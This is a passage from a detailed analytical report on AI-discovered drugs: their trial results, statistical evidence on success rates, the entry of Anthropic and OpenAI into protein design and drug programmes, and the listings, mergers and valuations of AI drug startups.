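Several cancer drugs have also shown early signs of benefit. Iambic's IAM1363 shrank tumours in 28% of patients with measurable disease, and Schrödinger's SGR-1505 produced a response in 22% of patients with certain lymphomas. Tumours seldom shrink this much without treatment, so the drugs are probably having an effect. But neither figure comes from a comparison with another treatment, and many cancer drugs that shrink tumours in small trials turn out not to help patients live longer.

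Good design hasn't prevented serious safety problems either. Schrödinger stopped developing another cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients in a Phase 1 trial died of causes related to the treatment. The deaths make it hard to accept ProMarket's claim that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of the wrong molecule, which it considers one of two reasons drugs fail, along with the wrong biology. However, the drug's target, rather than the molecule, may have been to blame.

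### New targets and new uses

Results have been worse where companies used AI to choose the biology. REC-994, once Recursion's lead drug, was an existing compound that Recursion tested against cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial of about 60 patients, the malformations shrank in 50% of those on the higher dose and 28% of those on placebo. With about 20 patients in each group, that gap could easily occur by chance. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others that had reached trials.

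REC-4881 looks more promising. Takeda developed the drug, and Recursion used AI to identify it as a possible treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which hundreds or thousands of polyps grow in the bowel and can turn into cancer. After about three months of treatment, the total size of patients' polyps had fallen by a median of 43%. At week 25, 12 weeks after patients stopped taking the drug, the median reduction was 53%.

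The trial is small and has no placebo group, but its result is more likely to be right than REC-994's was, because the reduction is large and polyps in this disease don't normally shrink much without treatment. The apparent improvement after treatment stopped is harder to interpret, since patients who did well could have been more likely to return for the later examination. According to PharmaVoice, the trial should finish in 2027.

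Verge Genomics used AI to look for the causes of ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Its drug VRG50635 missed the main efficacy goal of a Phase 1b trial. Levels of neurofilament, a protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells, rose in patients' blood, although Verge had expected them to fall. Almost every ALS drug fails, so the result reflects the difficulty of the disease at least as much as the quality of Verge's method.

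BenevolentAI's eczema cream, BEN-2293, also missed its goals in a 28-day Phase 2a trial with 91 adults. It was safe but didn't reduce itching or inflammation enough. Enveda is now testing ENV-294, a pill with a different origin, for the same disease.

Rentosertib is the only drug discussed here with a new, AI-chosen target and a positive result against placebo. The failures of REC-994, VRG50635 and BEN-2293 show that AI doesn't reliably choose good targets, but three failures aren't enough to show that it chooses them badly, since most conventional drugs also fail at this stage.

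### When Isomorphic expects its first trial

Demis Hassabis, Isomorphic's chief executive, originally said the company would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025. In July of that year, its president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune that it was getting ready to test them in people. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026. IntuitionLabs found no named clinical candidate by the end of that July. When Isomorphic announced its $5 billion round in November, it described its first programmes as still moving towards trials.

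A one-year delay is common in drug development and is weak evidence about the quality of the molecules. But it shows that even with good software, companies must still complete slow steps before a trial, such as testing safety in animals and making enough of the drug. MedCity News still describes Isomorphic as the cleanest test of whether AlphaFold's approach works for designing drugs.

Investors will have to wait until around the start of 2032 for Phase 2 to finish if Isomorphic's first trial starts at the end of 2026 and the drug moves through trials in Sertkaya's average times. Trials in cancer, one of Isomorphic's two main areas, can give hints earlier because researchers can see in Phase 1 whether tumours shrink.

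### Pooled success rates

A single trial can't show whether AI raises the success rate, so researchers have tried combining results across trials. Jayatunga and colleagues examined drugs from companies founded to use AI. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1 by December 2023, 21 (88%) succeeded. Ten had completed Phase 2, and four succeeded.

The Phase 1 success rate, 21 out of 24, is far above Chancellor's average of 47%, and chance can't explain a gap that large. But the average was above 75% before companies began dropping weak drugs at this stage, and a startup with only one or two drugs has a strong incentive to keep testing them. If AI startups continue with weak drugs as the industry used to, 75% is the right comparison. Drugs with a true pass rate of 75% would have at least 21 successes out of 24 about 12% of the time, so AI's advantage might be luck.

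Jayatunga and colleagues take the Phase 1 result as a sign that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties. This is reasonable, since molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates are more likely to pass Phase 1.

Four of ten drugs succeeded in Phase 2, a rate of 40% with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. The true rate could be well below Chancellor's 28% or more than twice as high. Even if AI made no difference and the true rate were 28%, at least four of ten drugs would succeed about 30% of the time.

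The comparison is somewhat more favourable to AI when the two phases are combined. Multiplying the success rates suggests that 35% of AI-discovered drugs entering Phase 1 would pass Phase 2, compared with 13% at Chancellor's rates and 22% at Sertkaya's. Combining the phases partly corrects for companies that let weak drugs through Phase 1, because those drugs should then fail in Phase 2. However, the 35% rests on only ten Phase 2 results.

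In the newer ASCO analysis of 117 drugs, 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. The analysis counted drugs whether or not they succeeded, so these figures don't give a success rate. It also found fewer completed Phase 2 programmes than Jayatunga and colleagues had more than two years earlier, so it must have used a different definition or covered different companies. Companies took a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first Phase 1 trial. That includes time spent building software and laboratories, but it is a useful corrective to claims about discovering a drug in 18 months.

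Bilodeau, writing for BioPharma Dive in July 2026, links to a 2025 article in *Nature Biotechnology* for the statement that AI drugs do better in Phase 1, and to the rentosertib trial paper for the warning that this advantage might not last. The trial paper states that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase 2 about as often as others, but its trial covers just one drug and can't establish a general rate. The only pooled Phase 2 figure is still Jayatunga's four out of ten.

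### How many programmes proof would take

Suppose the true Phase 2 success rate is 40% for AI-discovered drugs and 28% for others. The number of completed programmes needed to detect the difference is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

- p₀ is the usual success rate, here 0.28.
- p₁ is the success rate with AI, here 0.40.
- 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.
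- 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

The numerator is (0.880 + 0.412)², or 1.67. Dividing it by 0.12² gives 116 programmes, nearly 12 times as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had.

This assumes that 28% is exactly the right rate for comparison. If researchers must also measure the rate for conventional drugs, they need about 240 programmes in each group. The table shows how the number of programmes needed changes with the size of AI's effect.

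| True success rate with AI | Programmes needed if 28% is known | Needed in each group if both rates must be measured |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 335 | 690 |
| 40% | 116 | 240 |
| 50% | 35 | 73 |
| 56% | 22 | 45 |

If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate to 56%, 22 completed programmes would probably be enough to show it, and the field could reach that number within a few years. A modest improvement would take much longer to confirm, though it could still be worth a great deal of money.

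The drugs already in trials can't provide the 116 Phase 2 results needed to show an increase in the success rate from 28% to 40%. If 88% of the 117 drugs in the ASCO analysis pass Phase 1, only about 102 will ever enter Phase 2. The remaining results must come from drugs that haven't yet entered trials. Because Phase 2 lasts almost three years on average, proof of an increase probably won't arrive before the early 2030s.

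The choice of baseline matters even more than the number of drugs. A 40% success rate would be 12 percentage points above Chancellor's Phase 2 rate of 28.0% but only about four points above Sertkaya's 35.9%, and detecting the smaller improvement would take about 1,100 programmes.

### Easy targets and missing failures

Even 116 programmes would not prove that AI caused a higher success rate, because AI companies may choose easier targets. Suppose that drugs for well-understood targets pass Phase 2 45% of the time and drugs for new targets 20% of the time, whoever designs them. If 32% of conventional drugs and 80% of AI-discovered drugs have well-understood targets, their average success rates are 28% and 40% respectively. AI would seem to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points without improving any individual drug's chance of passing.

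These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Zasocitinib, GB-0895 and MindRank's pill all have targets that earlier drugs had shown to work. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, by Jayatunga and colleagues, considers whether such proven targets explain its Phase 1 result. In a passage reproduced by Levin, it responds that at least three of the drugs had new targets and that all three passed. Three drugs are too few to rule out the explanation, since even at Chancellor's 47% pass rate, all three would pass about one time in ten. Phase 1 also mainly tests safety, and a wrong target usually becomes apparent in Phase 2.

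Unreported failures could also bias the results. Companies announce good results quickly, but they can drop a drug without publishing the data. Exscientia's DSP-1181, widely described as the first AI-designed drug to enter trials, started Phase 1 in January 2020, and its developers abandoned it two years later with little publicity. Because the samples are so small, two unreported failures would lower Jayatunga's Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 33%, and one overlooked success would raise it to 45%.

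Companies often give business reasons for stopping work on a drug. In October 2025, for example, Bristol Myers Squibb dropped an immune drug designed by Exscientia as part of a cost-cutting programme. Companies seldom cut the drugs they believe in most, though this one may have been good and the company may have had better uses for its money. Chancellor's averages include such drugs as failures, so a study that leaves them out for AI companies and compares its result with Chancellor's would make AI look better than it is.

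The "AI drug" label can introduce bias. If people call zasocitinib an AI drug because it succeeded, but don't apply the label to similar drugs that failed, the success rate of "AI drugs" will rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

A better study would list AI-discovered drugs as they enter Phase 2, before anyone knows the results, and state what AI contributed to each. It would pair each with a conventional drug of the same type that entered Phase 2 at about the same time, for the same disease and with a similarly well-understood target. Any drug without a published result after a fixed time would count as a failure. The list would cost very little compared with the trials, and drug companies could compile much of it from their own records because they already fund both kinds of drug.

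### Why Ren Feng expects better results

Ren Feng, whose company would gain as much as any from evidence that AI raises success rates, acknowledges that no data yet show this. But he told Yicai Global in August that he firmly believes AI-driven development will do better than traditional methods. He said traditional research relies heavily on human experience, and AI adds a data-driven process.

Ren's argument is strongest for designing molecules, which fits the high Phase 1 success rate. It is weaker for Phase 2, because data on how patients respond to drugs with new targets are scarce. Insilico's drug should provide more data in 2029. Success would establish that AI can find a new target and design a working drug for it, which no large trial has yet shown. Confirming Ren's claim about success rates would still require results from many more drugs.

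## General AI companies and free models as competitors

Trial results that could set one company's drugs apart are years away. Until then, a startup needs something else that rivals can't copy or download. Its model, data, laboratory, patents and customers each give it some protection. That need became more urgent in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the general-purpose AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, bought biotech startups and used their own models to design proteins that bind disease targets.

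### What a startup can own

A company can lose much of its lead in models within months, while a drug takes ten years to develop. Five months after Isomorphic published IsoDDE's scores, OpenDDE's developers reported that their open model matched many of them, though Isomorphic probably still leads on unfamiliar molecules. Keeping a model secret stops rivals from copying it, but they can still build one that works as well.

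Data that is slow to collect gives a company a longer advantage over its competitors. A rival would need years to build a collection of patient tissue like Relation's or Noetik's, while a laboratory can measure in a few days whether a batch of antibodies binds. But private data isn't always better than public data. In Arc's virtual cell contest, two researchers using only data from public experiments beat Xaira, which had a large private collection.

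A startup's own laboratory is an advantage only while it is faster or cheaper than the laboratories its rivals can hire. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both had outside laboratories test their protein designs.

Drug patents last longest. The valuation model used earlier assumes about 11 years of protected sales. But a patent on one molecule doesn't stop a rival from designing another for the same target. Deucravacitinib had been on sale for about four years when Takeda's zasocitinib, which blocks the same enzyme, beat it in a trial. Better design software makes it easier for everyone to design rival molecules, so patents on drugs for popular targets may become less valuable.

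Customers stay mainly when switching is hard. Innovent waited months longer than planned for results from its AI system and is unlikely to replace it with a slightly better model. Lilly, by contrast, buys from several AI companies and can move work between them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI bought

Anthropic made its first purchase, Coefficient Bio, in April 2026. The Information reported a price of about $400 million in stock, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*. Coefficient had been operating in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the price was for its technology and how much for its team.

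Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine in July and announced the deal in October without giving a price. Mithril's only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. Atlas Venture, Bruce Booth's firm, had funded the company, and 11 outside laboratories did the experiments, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). Tranbarger chose the research direction and judged the results, while Claude handled much of the scheduling, data, contracts and email.

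Mithril was working on two inherited muscle diseases that break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Its drug is an antibody designed to restore that connection by binding to the cell at one end and the surrounding tissue at the other. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If both groups had eight mice, chance alone would produce a difference in deaths at least this favourable to the drug about one time in seven. The strength results are more encouraging, but the drug has yet to be shown to work in people.

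These are now Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes. Trials in people could begin in late 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

Mithril went from an idea to mouse results in less than 18 months using an AI system and laboratories that other companies can also pay to use. It owned little beyond its idea for a treatment, the data and any patents it had filed. Startups that have spent heavily on their own platforms may therefore face competition from very small companies as well as very large ones.

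Anthropic says it will work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, focusing on early, preclinical development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. It says it is doing this because the best way to find bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. If Anthropic keeps to this plan, more startups will compete with its software than with its drugs, which will have few startup competitors. In June it launched Claude Science, which connects scientific databases, analysis tools and AI agents. Experts told CBS News, in *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, that the product could be lucrative.

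Selling software while developing drugs could also put off customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that Anthropic might become a competitor to drugmakers, but says it is too early to judge. Isomorphic and Insilico have the same conflict of interest, and large drug companies have still signed contracts with them.

Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) that Anthropic has also set up its own biology laboratory. In September the company said Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with similarities to CRISPR. Mills notes that some scientists thought Anthropic had overstated the finding.

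OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio on 20 October for an undisclosed price. Orchestra makes AI agents that monitor studies, track a drug's timeline and warn of delays. OpenAI plans to combine them with Rosalind, its set of models and tools for life-science researchers. Orchestra is a greater threat to companies that use AI to manage drug development, such as Pathos and Formation, than to companies that design molecules. OpenAI was soon testing its models on molecular design too.

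### OpenAI's protein designs

On 24 November OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed minibinders, small proteins that bind to them. The model proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

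The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs and found signs of binding in 35, or 10.9%. The hits were spread very unevenly across the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If each target had the same number of designs, the hit rate was about 28% for IL-17A and less than 2% for TrkA.

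凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares OpenAI's 10.9% hit rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, an older model built specifically for protein design. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed. It is also hard to say how much of OpenAI's result came from GPT-6.2, because the specialised models may have improved or discarded its weak designs. A better test would give the same sequence and selection models protein shapes from both GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion, then compare hit rates on the same targets.

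In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the sequences of the binding loops in six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound their target. It also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 new versions (66%) still bound. These tasks are easier than designing a binder from scratch, since the starting molecules already worked. But drug companies spend much of their time altering molecules that already bind, so the results matter to startups that sell this service. To compete with them, GPT-6.2 would have to improve the molecules, which is harder than preserving their binding.

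OpenAI also ran purely computational tests. Its newest internal model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts to build a protein around a required fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In predicting where a small molecule sits on a protein, GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time and the specialised model DiffDock-L 50%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers. A test on unfamiliar molecules, like the one that exposed AlphaFold 3's weaknesses, would help show whether they did.

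General models are improving at these tasks quickly. On a test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57, up from 0.41 for the earlier GPT-5.6. General models could catch up while a startup spends two years building its own model for such a task. But general models are still weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. OpenAI hasn't yet tested whether its binders are selective, stable, active or safe enough to become drugs.

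### General models using specialised tools

In August, Anthropic got a higher hit rate than is typical by having Claude operate specialised models. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test on 15 targets in which Claude chose the binding site on each target, ran publicly available design and structure models, and selected the final candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic puts the typical hit rate at 10% to 15%.

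Four of OpenAI's five targets were also among Anthropic's 15, but the two companies used different methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that Claude is better than GPT-6.2 at protein design. Still, Anthropic's result suggests that, for now, a general model does well by directing specialised tools instead of replacing them. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of the designs from one version of Claude bound, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier public competition. But none of 90 designs bound a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface, and on the inflammation target TNFα, the generally weaker of two Claude models succeeded where the stronger one failed.

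The work was also cheap. A 48-hour run covering most of the targets could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the specialised models. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost at most $37,500, excluding Claude and the laboratory work. A specialist has usually needed weeks or months for each target. Claude was given about 30,000 tokens of written guidance on protein design. Anthropic has published this guidance, so some know-how a startup might once have sold is now free.

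Researchers are also trying to combine general language and protein modelling in a single model. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, connected a general language model to a protein structure model and trained it on proteins. Its accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. The work is at an early stage, and a larger model might lose less accuracy, but a general model that calls a specialised one avoids the problem.

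Chai therefore has to compete with general and free models used together. A customer can ask Claude or GPT-6 to run Boltz-2, so Chai's model has to be better by enough to justify its price. Chai still has an advantage in the kind of molecule it designs. Chai-2's 16% hit rate was for antibodies, a common type of drug, while Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders aren't a standard type of drug. This advantage may not last, because Divergence Labs is already using Claude to design antibodies.

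Customers that depend on a general model also have to accept its safety restrictions. Protein design can help people make biological weapons as well as medicines, and in August Anthropic was blocking protein design work for general users of Claude Fable 5. It has since started a programme that gives approved institutions wider access. A drug company that runs a specialised model on its own machines doesn't need that approval.

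### How a free model can earn money

Boltz's models are free for companies to use and modify. Boltz also has paying customers, whose use of "molecular tokens" has grown 50-fold since June, according to Dogum. A token is presumably one amino acid or atom, as in AlphaFold 3. The fact that Boltz counts tokens suggests that it charges at least some customers to run models on its computers, much as other AI companies charge for text.

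The growth figure is weak evidence of revenue, because Boltz's usage may have started at a low level. For example, a customer that screened 2,000 molecules in June and 100,000 in November would have increased its use 50-fold.

A company might pay for a model it can download for free because installing the software, finding enough chips and keeping everything running take work. Boltz's free models also serve as advertising. OpenAI used Boltz-2 to help select its protein designs, and developers of competing models routinely compare their models with it. But other companies can run the same free models for customers without paying Boltz. To keep its customers, Boltz has to offer better service, lower prices or improved versions that it doesn't give away.

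Large drug companies have further reasons to choose a free model. They can run it privately and train it further on their own experiments without helping a competitor. They also keep the finished model if the supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt. The extra training could improve predictions substantially, since Boltz-2 predicted binding reasonably well in only three of eight Recursion experiments. A company's own measurements may also be more consistent than the public ones Boltz-2 was trained on.

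But extra training doesn't always work, as King and colleagues found when they adapted Boltz-2 to pairs of proteins. It also requires engineers and a lot of relevant data, which favours large firms. Chai can offer a similar benefit with a closed model, as it does for Lilly, though the customer then depends more on Chai.

### The startups' reply

Some startups see the general AI companies as rivals. An unnamed person at XtalPi told 第一财经日报 that the arrival of major companies had made competition fiercer, and that these companies need another profitable use for their models after coding (*Anthropic收购一家一人药企，为何AI巨头纷纷杀入制药业？*, 2026).

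Other startups have become customers or partners. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six organisations that worked with its scientists. The table gives the results that Anthropic reports.

| Partner | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents | Human review time fell from more than 25 hours to less than 3 |
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning genetic instructions for cancer-fighting immune cells | One design was 70% shorter and produced about 10 times as many receptors |
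| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies for food allergy | Three removed the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells better than a standard drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving candidate molecules | The best version bound more than 10 times as tightly |
| The Column Group | Assessing disease targets for a new company | Claude assessed 45 target-disease pairs |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Planning early trials | A first analysis took one prompt instead of several days |

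These results are promising, but most lack a comparison with the same team working without Claude. BigHat, for instance, already combined AI with an automated laboratory and might have improved its molecules anyway.

Enveda's test is easier to interpret because human reviewers had checked the same 1,061 pages. Claude found all 11 problems they had found and seven they had missed. Enveda's manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, so the savings could be large. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, compared with about three months for people, though that figure may include time spent waiting for information and approval. None of this replaces PRISM, the model Enveda uses to identify plant molecules, and Enveda can buy general software for its paperwork while keeping its own data and drugs.

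Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to estimate whether trials will succeed, which is more worrying for startups because it is close to what Natural Constant wants to sell. Four days before Anthropic announced its partnership with Bristol, the drugmaker also led the funding round for Pathos, whose agents help plan cancer drug development. Bristol evidently hasn't decided that either a specialist or a general model is enough on its own.

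OpenAI, too, is a partner of some startups as well as a potential rival. It has invested in Chai, so it would gain if Chai succeeded, even as GPT-6 becomes better at designing proteins. It also trained a small protein model, GPT-4b micro, for its work with the startup Retro Biosciences, as described in OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. Such partnerships give a startup access to models and computing power it could hardly afford on its own. The risk to the startup depends largely on who controls the data. If a contract lets the AI company train its general models on a startup's experiments, the startup's competitors may soon be able to buy access to the improved models.

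## Listings, mergers and closures

Contracts with drug companies and AI laboratories bring money into a startup, but its investors profit only when they sell their shares or the startup pays them some of its cash. They usually wait for the startup to list on a stock market, sell itself to another company, or sell one of its drugs.

In a listing, also called an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells new shares to the public and keeps the money. Its earlier investors normally agree not to sell their shares for about six months, a period known as the lock-up, and then sell gradually at the market price.

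When another company buys the startup, it pays in cash or in its own shares. Investors who receive shares still depend on how well the buyer does.

If a startup sells a drug, it receives the cash and can spend it on research or pay it out to shareholders. Nimbus, which discovered the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, kept each of its main programmes in a separate subsidiary so it could sell one, pass the money to its owners and keep the other programmes.

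### How a high valuation can get in the way

The startup in the earlier funding example sold 20 million preferred shares at $5 each, raising $100 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million. Suppose founders, employees and early backers hold its other 80 million shares, all ordinary. If another company buys the startup, the preferred investors will either take their $100 million back first or convert to ordinary shares and take 20% of the price, whichever pays more.

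| Sale price | Preferred investors receive | Ordinary shareholders receive | Per ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $80 million | Nothing | $0 |
| $150 million | $100 million | $50 million | $0.63 |
| $300 million | $100 million | $200 million | $2.50 |
| $500 million | $100 million | $400 million | $5.00 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | $10.00 |

In a $150 million sale, the preferred investors get back the $100 million they invested, two thirds of the price, although they own only a fifth of the shares. The founders have little reason to accept such an offer. The preferred investors, who can often block a sale, also make no profit unless the price exceeds the last valuation of $500 million. If they had invested the same amount at a valuation of $200 million, they would profit from any price above $200 million.

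Few buyers can pay enough to satisfy the investors in the largest rounds. J.P. Morgan counted 80 biopharma acquisitions in the first half of 2026, worth a total of $96 billion upfront, according to BioPharma Dive (2026). The average upfront price was $1.2 billion, about a third of Chai's July valuation and less than a sixth of the $7.7 billion Isomorphic has raised.

When a company lists, its preferred shares normally convert to ordinary ones and lose their priority in payouts. Eikon Therapeutics, a California cancer drug developer, listed in February 2026 at $18 a share. Its private investors had paid an average of $34.42, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Eikon steps down into Nasdaq*, so the listing price was 48% below their average. They had invested $1.1 billion in total. At the listing price, the company was worth $972 million, including $381 million of new cash, so the shares that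 existed before the listing were worth $591 million.

Selling a drug can also disappoint investors. The buyer pays only for that drug, not for the software and other programmes included in the startup's last valuation. If the startup sells its best drug for less than investors had hoped, it may struggle to raise more money for the rest of its work.

### What became of the 2021 generation

Several AI drug companies went public during or just after the biotech boom of 2021. Investors who kept their shares have mostly done badly, according to *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* (Bell, 2026).

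| Company | Listing | Value near its peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | April 2021, at $18 a share | About $7 billion, July 2021 | Just under $4 a share in October 2026, or about $2 billion |
| Exscientia | October 2021, at $22 | About $3 billion, October 2021 | Merged into Recursion in November 2024, in a deal that valued it at $688 million |
| BenevolentAI | April 2022, at about €10 | About €1.5 billion, April 2022 | Left the Amsterdam exchange in March 2025 |
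| Verge Genomics | Never listed | – | Its ALS drug failed in an early trial |

The $2 billion valuation for Recursion assumes that the company still has the roughly 520 million shares it had in late 2025, about three times as many as in 2021. It issued the new shares to fund research and buy Exscientia. Because of those extra shares, the company's total value has fallen less from its peak than its share price has, by about 70% compared with about 90%.

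Exscientia, based in Oxford, stopped work on a cancer drug in 2023, and its board dismissed its founder and chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, in February 2024 over relationships with employees. By the time it agreed to merge with Recursion that August, its shares had fallen roughly 80% from their debut price, Bell reports. The companies said they would combine Recursion's strength in biology with Exscientia's in chemistry and save about $100 million a year.

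Exscientia's shareholders received 0.7729 Recursion shares for each of their own. With Recursion at $4 a share, that is worth $3.09, so someone who bought Exscientia at $22 and kept the shares has lost 86%. The cuts continued after the merger. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994 and other programmes, and the next month it laid off about a fifth of its staff to make its cash last longer.

Rising interest rates hurt all biotech shares after 2021. The XBI, an index fund that tracks them, fell from $168 in early 2021 to $64 around 2023, a drop of 62%, BioPharma Dive reports. Much of the early fall in Recursion's and Exscientia's shares therefore probably had little to do with AI. But by August 2026 the XBI had recovered to new heights, while in October Recursion was still 78% below its listing price. The general downturn can't explain that gap, and Recursion's failed drugs and large issues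 of new shares are more likely causes.

BenevolentAI listed by merging with a shell company that had already raised money on the exchange. A year later its eczema cream failed, and within weeks it announced plans to cut about half its staff. Its shares fell below €1 in 2024. The board argued that leaving the exchange would save money and give the company more flexibility. Investors who stayed received shares in a private holding company and could no longer sell their shares on an exchange.

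BenevolentAI's one clear scientific success was identifying baricitinib as a COVID-19 treatment, but Eli Lilly owned the drug, so the discovery did little for BenevolentAI's shareholders. An AI company can earn almost nothing from a correct prediction about a drug unless it owns the drug or has a contract that pays for the discovery.

Verge raised $98 million in December 2021. Its most advanced programme, an ALS drug, failed, and Bilodeau lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks, but the company had also signed contracts to find targets for larger drugmakers. Verge never went public, so its investors' losses can't be measured from a share price.

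### The listings of 2025 and 2026

The next group of AI companies listed in a stronger market, with mixed results. The table shows how their shares moved from the offer price. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Company | Listing | Raised | Offer price | First day | Later change from offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico | 30 December 2025 | $293 million | HK$24.05 | +25% | – |
| Eikon | February 2026 | $381 million | $18 | −17% | −41% around the end of March |
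| Generate | February 2026 | $400 million | $16 | −21% | −11% on 10 July |
| Iambic | October 2026 | $150 million | $16 | – | +53% on 16 October |

Insilico listed in Hong Kong, where Lilly and the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed in advance to buy some of the shares, according to Dogum. Lilly has since become Insilico's largest disclosed customer. Its investment showed confidence in Insilico, but Lilly also had a business reason to want a supplier with plenty of cash.

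Eikon is a borderline case because it uses microscopes and machine learning to track single proteins in living cells but licensed its leading cancer drug from another company. Axios (2026) put its value at listing at $908 million, about half its $1.85 billion valuation in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Merck Veteran-Led Eikon Drops After $381 Million Upsized IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $15 on the first day, and a quarterly review by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports a later fall of about 41%.

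Generate sold 25 million shares in its IPO at a valuation of about $2 billion, according to BioCentury's *Generate IPO meets goal, but shares sink in aftermarket* (2026). By the end of the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.6 billion, based on the shares listed in its filings (Bloomberg Law's *Flagship-Backed Generate Falls 21% After $400 Million US IPO*, 2026). The share price had partly recovered to $14.32 by 10 July (FinancialContent's *Generate Biomedicines, Inc*, 2026).

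BioPharma Dive reported in the spring that Generate and Eikon had both gone public below their earlier private valuations. Public investors were mostly buying companies built around one or a few drugs. The best performer at the time was Veradermics, which is developing a hair-loss treatment. Ben Zercher, an analyst at PitchBook, said that larger platform companies, whose value rests on a method for finding many drugs, were "testing how far investor appetite can extend".

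This time, most other new drug stocks were doing well. By August, 20 drug developers had listed in 2026, and 16 were trading at least 20% above their debut price, according to BioPharma Dive. Generate was one of the other four if it was still near its July price. A lack of late-stage drugs can't explain its poor start either, because it had an asthma drug in Phase 3. Investors may have thought $2 billion was too much for a platform and a drug with a proven target.

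Iambic, which designs small-molecule drugs with AI, had a much better start. It sold close to 9.4 million shares at $16 in its IPO, and two days later they traded at around $24.50. Before the IPO, it had raised $462 million privately since its launch in 2019, according to *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO* (Wu, 2026), and used some of it to bring a targeted cancer drug into early trials.

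The rise gave Iambic's new shareholders a paper gain of about $80 million. It also means the company might have raised the same money by selling fewer shares. Iambic sought less than the median biotech listing in the first quarter, which raised $287.5 million. A smaller offering may be easier to sell at a rising price, but two days of trading are too few to tell whether Iambic will end up like Recursion.

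### A merger between sister companies

Valo Health tried to list in 2021 by merging with a shell company at a valuation of about $2.8 billion, but called off the deal that November as the market weakened. On 11 November 2026, Valo and Montai Therapeutics, both private companies founded by the venture firm Flagship Pioneering, announced that they would merge under Valo's name and chief executive, Brian Alexander.

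Valo uses patient data and AI to look for the causes of disease. Its contracts include a Parkinson's disease collaboration with the German company Merck KGaA. Valo Health (2025) announced the deal a year before the merger, with a headline value of more than $3 billion. Montai brings its own chemistry platform and MTAI-1025, a pill for ulcerative colitis that is in Phase 1. Dogum reports that the merged company will also develop a pill for eczema.

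The companies didn't disclose the terms. Because Flagship founded both, the exchange of shares is weaker evidence of their value than a purchase by an outsider would be. It also gives investors no cash. The merged company may find it easier to list than Valo would alone, because it has a drug in trials, but almost every biotech that listed in the first quarter of 2026 had a drug in Phase 2 or later. Flagship will probably have to fund more trials, or find someone else to, before it can sell its stake at a good price.

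### The drug sale that paid well

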